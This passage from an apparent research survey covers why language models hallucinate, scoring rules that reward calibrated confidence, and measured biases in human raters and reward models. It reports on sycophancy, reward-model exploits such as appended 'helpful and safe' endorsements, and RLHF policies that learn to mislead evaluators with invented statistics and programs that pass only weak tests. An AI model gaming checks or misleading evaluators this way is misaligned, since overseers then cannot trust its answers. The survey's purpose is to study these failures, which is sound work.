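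The bound must be consistent with models that never err. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check several such models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. A model that perfectly copies the distribution of real text passes the validity test almost perfectly, so the bound does not imply any errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" fails half the test, but its δ is close to 1 because it puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in real text. A model that only recites passages from its training set has a large δ for a similar reason, if much valid text is missing from that set.

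Hallucination isn't inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids it by using a database of answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. But to stop making errors about unlearnable facts, a language model must depart from the probabilities it learned in pretraining, and that change has to come from post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

How often a pretrained model errs depends on how hard the validity test is. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen. A birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues study an idealised set of such facts, in which each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question. With a probability of at least 99%,

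err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose a training set contains 100 million birthday statements, 20% of which concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. With δ at zero, the other two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

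The singleton rate comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much remains unseen. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicates how many of the birthdays people will ask about never appeared there. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on answers that weren't in the data, so those answers can be treated as if they were picked at random after training.

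The supplement also gives an algorithm that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer in the training text, guesses uniformly on questions whose answers it hasn't seen, and outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the phrase appears in the training text. Adding more admissions of ignorance to that text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because they teach the model how often writers decline to answer a question, not whether the model has learned the answer.

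The bound explains why models rarely get the capital of France wrong, because that fact appears many times. It doesn't explain why models have often invented references, since titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, in CVs and on web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They attribute some counting errors to the model too. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. A model receives such a word as a few tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out before answering and correctly counted one.

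### Why guessing wins under 0-1 grading

Post-training could teach a model which facts it lacks, but a grade of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else works against this. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a grade, whatever the model believes. At least one answer is right, so the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer being right must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while "I don't know" always scores 0. For example, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

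Ranking models by accuracy can therefore favour the one that makes more errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, compares two models on a set of factual questions. One was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, and it ranks higher on accuracy than the other, which was right on 22% but wrong on only 26%. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

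RLVR usually gives the same grades as these benchmarks, so the proof applies to it as a training reward. On any single question, a wrong figure and "I don't know" both earn 0, so by the odds formula of the previous section, training does not change their relative odds. The pressure to guess comes from questions that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose it can only guess on all unfamiliar questions or abstain on all of them, and its guesses are right one time in ten. Guessing then earns 0.1 on average. With β = 0.04, the best policy's odds of guessing are exp(0.1/0.04) ≈ 12 times the starting odds.

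### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy is old, and some school examinations use it. Give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of (0.6 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 90% chance has an expected score of +0.6. (The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.) Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and restores 0-1 grading.

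Giving partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, a model again maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its confidence is above t. The two versions are interchangeable for training with GRPO, because shifting and scaling all the rewards alike leaves the advantages unchanged. If the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards, the differences between rewards are 1/(1 − t) times as large in the version with penalties, so a fixed KL penalty restrains the model less.

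The mathematics doesn't determine t. Anthropic has used a score of +1 for right and −1 for wrong, which sets t at 50%. That threshold is too lenient for a question about the load limit of a lift and perhaps too strict for a guess at what an acronym stands for. Horokh and Rizzo note that the same question can call for different penalties, since a wrong birthday is usually harmless but could be serious if a hospital uses it to identify a patient.

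### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose to avoid the choice by using what they call an open rubric, in which each question states what a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are worth. When the penalty is hidden, how cautious a model should be depends on a value it can't see. When the penalty is stated, the best behaviour at every threshold is to answer whenever confidence exceeds the stated t, so the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back elsewhere. They call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

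They tested how the proposal changes incentives, using four models from late 2025 and 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce hallucination, they used a simple method in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and replies "I don't know" if they don't. Under ordinary accuracy grading, this lowered all four models' scores. The accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 fell from 0.49 to 0.36, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question included a stated penalty of 1 for errors, the method raised all four scores, and Grok 4's rose from 0.22 to 0.26.

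The method also helped when the question announced that there was no penalty, but that comparison is less informative because abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so Kalai and colleagues switched to a procedure that picks the better of the two answers. The original method also did better under a hidden penalty of 1, and by a wider margin for Grok 4 (0.02 to 0.21), so the penalty alone was enough to reward caution in this experiment. Announcing the penalty also lets a developer require caution on some questions without losing accuracy on others.

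Models don't necessarily follow a scoring rule they have read. With announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. Users also rarely state a threshold, and a model that behaves well with a stated threshold may not choose a sensible one by itself.

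### Rewards for stated confidence

A penalty at a single threshold rewards the model only for knowing which side of t it is on. A developer who wants a usable probability can ask for one and score it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

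c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward simplifies to

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. An honest report therefore earns p² on average, and any other report earns (q − p)² less. At p = 0.6, the model averages 0.36 if it reports 0.6, 0.2 if it reports 1, and 0 if it reports 0.

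This reward amounts to asking the model the same question at every threshold above and averaging the grades. A model that states confidence q in effect answers at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above it. With the version of the grade that gives partial credit t for abstaining, the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q + (1 − q²)/2 for a right answer and (1 − q²)/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these and subtracting 1 gives 2q − q² and −q², which are exactly the rewards that Damani and colleagues use.

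The squared term is a proper scoring rule, so it encourages honest reports of confidence on its own. The correctness term removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. Without it, an honest report on an answer with probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 when p is 0.6, while nonsense stated with zero confidence earns 0. With the correctness term, nonsense still earns 0, but the 60% answer earns 0.36 on average.

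Other proper scoring rules can fail here even with the correctness term. The logarithmic rule charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest report then earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 this is about −0.07. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, scores 0, so the model does better by giving that answer than by giving one that is probably right.

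| Chance that the answer is right | Honest report, correctness and Brier | Honest report, correctness and log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic rule, the reward falls as p rises from 0 to about 27%, and an honest attempt earns more reward than deliberate failure only when p is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues saw a model learn this deliberate failure on a toy task, but not on a set of real questions.

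Theorem 1 of their paper states the two properties that the Brier version has. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Among answers with honest confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. They generalise this to rewards of the form λc − S(q, c), where S is any proper scoring rule written as a cost and λ is the weight on correctness. The second property holds if and only if

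S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1

The left side is the scoring rule's penalty for a right answer minus its penalty for a wrong one when the model states confidence p. At low confidence, the penalty is larger for a right answer. The bonus λ must cover the difference, or the model can earn more reward by choosing answers that are less likely to be right. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic rule, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough.

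With a bounded scoring rule, some bonus λ for right answers is guaranteed to work, but a developer still has to choose one that is large enough. If λ were only 0.5, an answer with an honestly stated 40% chance of being right would have an expected score of −0.04 under the Brier version, which is lower than the score for nonsense. An unbounded rule may do little harm if λ is large. With λ = 5, the logarithmic rule gives deliberate failure a higher expected score only when the alternative is an answer with less than about a 2% chance of being right.

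The Brier version has a drawback on hard questions. Because the expected reward for an honest report is p², raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the reward, compared with 0.05 under 0-1 grading. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 0.09. The reward therefore gives little incentive to improve on the questions the model is least likely to get right, although the best possible policy is still the one that is right most often.

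### What the model and the developer must already have

All these rewards need an answer key or another judge to decide whether c is 1 or 0. Any confidence they train is therefore confidence that the judge will mark the answer correct. If the key wrongly lists the poverty rate as 14.1%, a model that answers 14.1% with complete confidence earns full marks. If the judge were a human rater who can't check figures, an honest report of 80% confidence would mean that raters approve of such answers 80% of the time.

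These scoring rules also need questions with one definite answer. Kalai and colleagues treat a longer response as an error if it contains any falsehood. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, then has only a 36% chance of being counted as correct. At a threshold of 0.75, the model should refuse to write it, though most readers would prefer a biography with the doubtful claims removed or marked. The right answer can also depend on context that the model never sees. For example, an answer about mobile phones may be wrong if the person who asked about "phones" meant landlines.

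Finally, the model has to be able to estimate its own accuracy. Any answer it gives is either right or wrong, so the probability p describes only what a predictor with limited information and computing power can work out. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best report is 60% every time, which scores an average of 0.36 under the Brier version. If it can distinguish them perfectly, it reports 100% for the right answers and 0% for the wrong ones, and averages 0.6. Both sets of reports are perfectly calibrated. With penalised grading at t = 0.75, a model that can't distinguish them should abstain on every question and score 0, while one that can should answer only the 60 it gets right and score 60 in total.

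The model has learned the same 60 answers in both cases. Calibration lets users see where a model lacks knowledge, but it doesn't teach the model the missing facts.

Honest confidence imposes some consistency across replies. If a model gives the poverty rate as 11.4% with 60% confidence in one reply and as 13.2% with 70% confidence in another, at least one of the confidence levels is too high, because the two rates can't both be right and the confidence levels add up to more than 100%. Each reply is scored separately, but overstating confidence in either one lowers that reply's expected score.

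### Whether grading explains why hallucination persists

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the claim that hallucination is mainly an incentive problem. They argue that it results from the structure of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. In their view, these networks cannot have the kind of uncertainty and self-knowledge that the claim assumes. If so, better grading could not teach a network to admit ignorance when it should, because the network would have nothing to base the admission on.

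This objection doesn't undermine the proof that guessing beats abstaining under 0-1 grading, which holds even for a model with no self-knowledge. It is a bigger problem for the remedy of penalizing wrong answers, because a model with no information about its own reliability could respond only by answering everything or abstaining at random. The experiment with the four models counts against the strong form of the objection. When the penalty was hidden, double-checking lowered Grok 4's share of wrong answers by about 32 percentage points and its share of right answers by about 13. Right and wrong answers were almost equally common before the check, so abstaining at random would have removed nearly equal numbers of each. The model's answers therefore contain information about its errors that a reward could use, whether or not that counts as self-knowledge.

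Another difficulty is that a benchmark can affect a model only through the choices of developers who want a high score, such as which data, training methods and finished models they keep. OpenAI itself concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues show that most benchmarks reward guessing and that a method for reducing errors can lower accuracy, but they don't measure how often developers have rejected such a method for that reason. When the training reward itself is 0 or 1, the scoring affects the model directly.

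Grading answers 0 or 1 encourages a model to guess, but it doesn't necessarily reward the model for sounding certain. If a program checks only the final figure, "11.4%, but I'm not sure" scores the same as "11.4%". A confident tone must then come from the pretraining text or from a reward that depends on wording, such as a human rater's judgement.

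## Measurements of what human raters and reward models prefer

A confident tone earns more reward only if the judge prefers it. Researchers can measure such preferences without training a policy. They either look for patterns in raters' past choices, or change one feature of an answer and ask for a new judgement.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted

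P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where each φ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on which reply has more of the feature, and α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a sum of readable parts. It predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%, so the list probably covers most of what a reward model could use.

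All else equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being chosen, but GPT-4 labeled which reply was more truthful, and its labels may reflect some of the raters' misconceptions.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used a language model to label each user's claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, and to grade each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's judgment of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority verdict of human judges on 92% of 299 test replies.

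The graded examples come from hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena records the votes of people who compare replies, usually from two different models, on a public website. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries each chose among four replies. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

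| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. The overall gaps look small partly because many pairs tie. Among the other pairs, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which is not far from the effect in the older study. The interpretation has changed because raters often preferred agreement where the user was right.

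The data can still do harm. When the user is right, a reply that agrees because the claim is true looks the same as one that agrees with everything, so a reward model can learn to agree with everything even when raters choose well. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was widest for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most damage. However, these comparisons don't control for other features. A model that agrees more may also write better, and voters may have chosen it for its writing.

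### Confident wording and hedges

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) directly tested how tone affects human judgments of answers. Researchers generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to choose between answers and to mark errors. People preferred the assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted the error marking, so a confident tone can hide factual mistakes even from people asked to find them. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual errors and inconsistency.

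A more recent experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), tested hedges in a task where people accept or reject what an AI partner tells them. In one condition, the experimenters added a hedge to all of the wrong messages and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, and people's estimates of how likely they were to be correct fell by 17 points. Acceptance of correct messages hardly changed. In another condition, the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct messages. Acceptance fell by 16 points on the wrong messages it hedged and by 18 points on correct ones. Neither of these last two drops was statistically significant, and the first condition had only 36 wrong messages, so the effect sizes are rough.

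People evidently use hedges when the hedges are informative. But if their acceptance of answers were a training reward, each honest hedge on a wrong answer would lower the policy's reward by about 25 points, whereas a proper scoring rule would raise it.

### Reward models exaggerate surface features

A reward model could copy its raters' biases or make them worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which happens by giving people and reward models the same pairs of edited answers.

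To test whether a reward model favours jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to add jargon and change as little else as possible. Existing answers with jargon may also be longer or more expert, so comparing them with jargon-free answers wouldn't show which of these features the reward model favoured. Because rewriting can alter an answer in other ways, they had the model rewrite the result again without the jargon. They then compared the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting were present in both.

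They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

When nothing else differed, the reward models favoured these features, while people slightly disliked them. On average, the amount of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was over half for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists.

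The training data partly explain this. When only one of two replies used jargon, the original annotators had chosen the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may reflect other qualities that tend to accompany jargon in ordinary answers. A reward model that learns to treat jargon as a sign of quality will also reward it in answers that lack those qualities.

By contrast, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though often in different pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used general-purpose language models as judges, the models chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a language model, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did for helpfulness, could therefore increase the reward for flattery.

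Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on extra examples in which the biased version loses. This reduced the average conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but conflict over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. All four reward models had learned from the same preference data, so reward models trained on other data may behave differently. None of the five features is a factual error, although a vague answer is harder to prove wrong.

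*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) reports that reward models used for RLHF tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. A language model trained on such a reward scores best by always stating maximum confidence.

### Recognising factual errors

*RewardBench 2* tests whether reward models can pick out an accurate answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built its factuality set from 475 questions that people had put to chatbots. They collected answers from nine language models, prompting normally for some and asking for subtle factual errors in others. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of cases where it disagreed with GPT-4o.

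A reward model gets a question right if it gives the accurate answer the highest score of the four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These were the results for some leading models of 2025:

| Model | Factuality score |
|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72B) | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge | 67.4% |

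Reward models detect many errors. They score lowest on the test when all the wrong answers are natural, meaning that a language model made the errors by itself. Malik and colleagues take this to mean that reward models are good at detecting planted errors, probably because a planted error goes against what a language model would normally write. One rejected answer about cricket, for example, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. A natural error is one a language model was likely enough to write, and a reward model built from a similar language model may also treat it as plausible. The final set of 475 cases mixes natural and planted errors (213 and 269, apparently counted before the last few removals), so its scores probably overstate how well reward models catch the errors a policy makes by itself.

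The labels have the same weakness, since a misconception shared by GPT-4o and Claude counts as accurate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for bad labels with a method from educational testing that flags questions strong test-takers get wrong unexpectedly often. About half of the 20 factuality items it examined had real labelling faults. But the method only works when strong models disagree with the label, so it can't find errors that all of them make. The method also mixes truth with helpfulness. One supposed mislabel concerns a request to describe a "frozen Venusian planet", where the preferred answer truthfully explained that Venus is not frozen but didn't supply the imaginary description.

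### Small edits that reverse a choice

A reward model that responds to the facts should keep its ranking when only the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested this with pairs of answers made from TruthfulQA. The winning answer in each pair was the benchmark's best answer, and the losing answer came from a Llama model and had low textual similarity to the reference answers.

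The experimenters took the pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking in two ways:

- **Paraphrase.** They calculated which words affected the score most, had GPT-4o reword those parts without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times.
- **Added phrases.** They attached a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the right answer and an endorsement such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the wrong one, trying up to five pairs of phrases.

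Paraphrasing reversed 63% and 64% of the correct rankings made by two recent Skywork reward models, and adding phrases reversed 85% and 72%. On harmlessness pairs from hh-rlhf, the two methods reversed between 33% and 41%.

These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't give the rate for ordinary rewording. The added phrases also change more than the style, since a person who couldn't check the date of the Declaration of Independence might reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning. The worry is that the endorsement takes no effort to write and raises the score of a false answer just as easily as a true one.

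Before any editing, both Skywork models ranked only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Yet one of them, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.6% on RewardBench 2. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, which the reward models may have learned from text or from raters. Or the labels may be unreliable, because nobody checked the losing answers for truth, and a true answer in unusual words could count as a loser. The reference answers also differ in style from text written by language models. A reward model can score high on one factuality test and low on another, but we can't tell from these results how often these models prefer a falsehood.

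### Whether a reward model knows the facts

A reward model may score a false answer above a true one because it doesn't encode the relevant fact, or because it encodes the fact but gives it too little weight. Adding knowledge to the model helps only in the first case.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the same data. Moving from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion raised the factuality score from 74.3% to 81.3%. This suggests that some of the smaller model's errors came from missing knowledge, since larger models generally store more facts, though they may also be better at spotting contradictions within an answer.

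Other results suggest that preference data affect how much weight a reward model gives to factual accuracy. Two reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.3% on factuality with one set of preference data and 62.9% with the Skywork data. Preference data contain few of the facts in the test, so the weaker reward model probably had much of the same knowledge but had learned to rely on other features of the responses.

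Sharma and colleagues got a similar result without any retraining. They used Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, but before each question they added a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These answers were more truthful than those the same reward model chose without the added conversation. The reward model therefore had some information about truth, but that information had too little influence on its usual scores.

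Neither remedy helps with a fact that appeared after the reward model's training data ended. The model can score last month's poverty figures only on whether they look plausible. With access to sources, the reward depends on the published figures instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) argues for a reward that checks answers against retrieved documents. It gives an example in which a language model, comparing two answers without documents, put other qualities ahead of factual correctness. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it fits Ouyang and colleagues' finding that human raters' feedback reduced invented details when the source text was on the screen.

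### The "polite liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives a philosophical account of how rater preferences affect a model. It starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression.

DeVilling argues that raters choose answers that look complete and polished, and mark down those that admit uncertainty. Because RLHF trains a model to produce what raters choose, the model learns to assert what makes a good impression, whether or not the evidence supports it, which is bullshit by Frankfurt's definition. The argument doesn't require the model to have beliefs or intentions. In one of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot without a clock gives the exact time in Tokyo, then admits when challenged that it couldn't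 have known.

In DeVilling's view, good calibration of a model's internal probabilities wouldn't be enough on its own. A model could give 50 answers, each with an internal probability of 70%, get exactly 35 right, and still state all 50 as fact.

DeVilling cites other studies on what raters prefer rather than measuring it. The measurements support part of the argument, since people prefer assertive answers, and reward models give higher scores to stated confidence and several other signs of expertise that people don't value when they see them in isolation. But DeVilling's description of RLHF as a system in which "truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer never raises its reward, is too strong. In hh-rlhf, truthfulness made raters more likely to choose a reply, and on RewardBench 2 the best reward models picked the accurate answer more than three times as often as chance.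 The reward depends partly on whether an answer is accurate and partly on the impression it makes. The argument is strongest for questions that neither the rater nor the reward model can check, where the reward can depend only on the impression.

The experiment on hedges also complicates the claim that people punish honesty about uncertainty. Participants accepted hedged wrong messages less often than unhedged ones, as sensible readers should, but they still accepted 59% of the unhedged ones. To make hedging worthwhile, a reward must penalise unhedged errors more than hedged ones, which requires identifying the errors.

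This limits DeVilling's remedy, which is to train raters to penalise unjustified assertions. It would work when a model states the current time in Tokyo, because a rater knows that a system without a clock can't tell the time. To catch a wrong poverty rate in a fluent paragraph, the rater would have to look the figure up.

### From a measured bias to a trained policy

A bias in a reward model affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it and can gain reward by producing more of them. Auditing the reward model on fixed answers doesn't reveal whether this will happen. A small bias can have a large effect when β, the KL penalty coefficient, is small. At 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their own training runs, a 59% preference for the more agreeable answer would multiply the odds of the policy giving that answer by more than 1,000 at the optimum. Even a large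 bias has no effect if the policy never writes the kind of answer that triggers it.

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts the outcome of training. They trained the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine general tasks, which was 54.1 before training. A reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised this average to 60.2, while the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised it only to 54.5. That reward model and the policy both came from Llama 3.1 8B, but they started from versions with different post-training. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch mattered more than the benchmark score. Very poor reward models did produce poor policies, so the benchmark can still rule out the worst ones.

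It is similarly unclear whether a policy in training would find the edits that reversed rankings. The experimenters used calculations from inside the reward model to find damaging paraphrases. A policy is trained only on the final score, and the KL penalty discourages unusual wording, so it may never find the same weakness. A sentence assuring the reader that the answer is helpful and safe is much easier to find by chance, and a policy that produces it once could learn to end every answer that way.

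## Training experiments with rewards from human judgement

To find out whether a policy exploits its judge's weaknesses, researchers have to train the policy and then score it with a more reliable measure than its training reward. Human scores are expensive, so the first systematic experiments used scores from a model instead.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human raters. They labelled pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Scoring with the gold model took little effort, so they could plot its scores at every stage.

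They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning. Both times the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

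α measures how much the first steps help, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors use up the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (round numbers for illustration), the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 takes d to 3 and the gain falls to 0.75.

Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons delayed the decline in gold score. A KL penalty mostly acted like stopping training early, because it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy.

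However, the gold judge is also a language model. If it scores a popular misconception above the correct answer, a policy that learns the misconception counts as improved. The curves show that optimisation widens the gap between the two judges' scores, but they don't show how accurate either judge is, which has to be measured separately.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023) reduced over-optimisation by training several reward models and combining their scores cautiously. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles help but don't eliminate the problem, because the reward models share some errors. For example, they could all learn a misconception from the same raters.

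### A study in which people accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, replaced the gold judge with separate measurements of whether an answer was correct and whether people with limited time thought it was. They used two tasks with known correct answers.

The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The policy, built on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's recorded judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

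The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems with about 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed them all. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for this task. In a pilot, their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so a program earned a training reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest benchmark tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

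After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but people approved more of the answers:

| Set-up | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
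|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first set-up and 18.3 in the third. The rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, people's verdicts ended up less accurate than chance.

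Both the trained and untrained models invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained one invented more convincing evidence, such as official-looking statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests trains it quite directly to write programs that pass simple tests even when they are wrong.

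When Wen and colleagues also trained policies on actual correctness, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. On QuALITY, the arguments became less convincing because the policies were not rewarded for convincing evaluators, who more often said they were unsure. This control suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The re-examination

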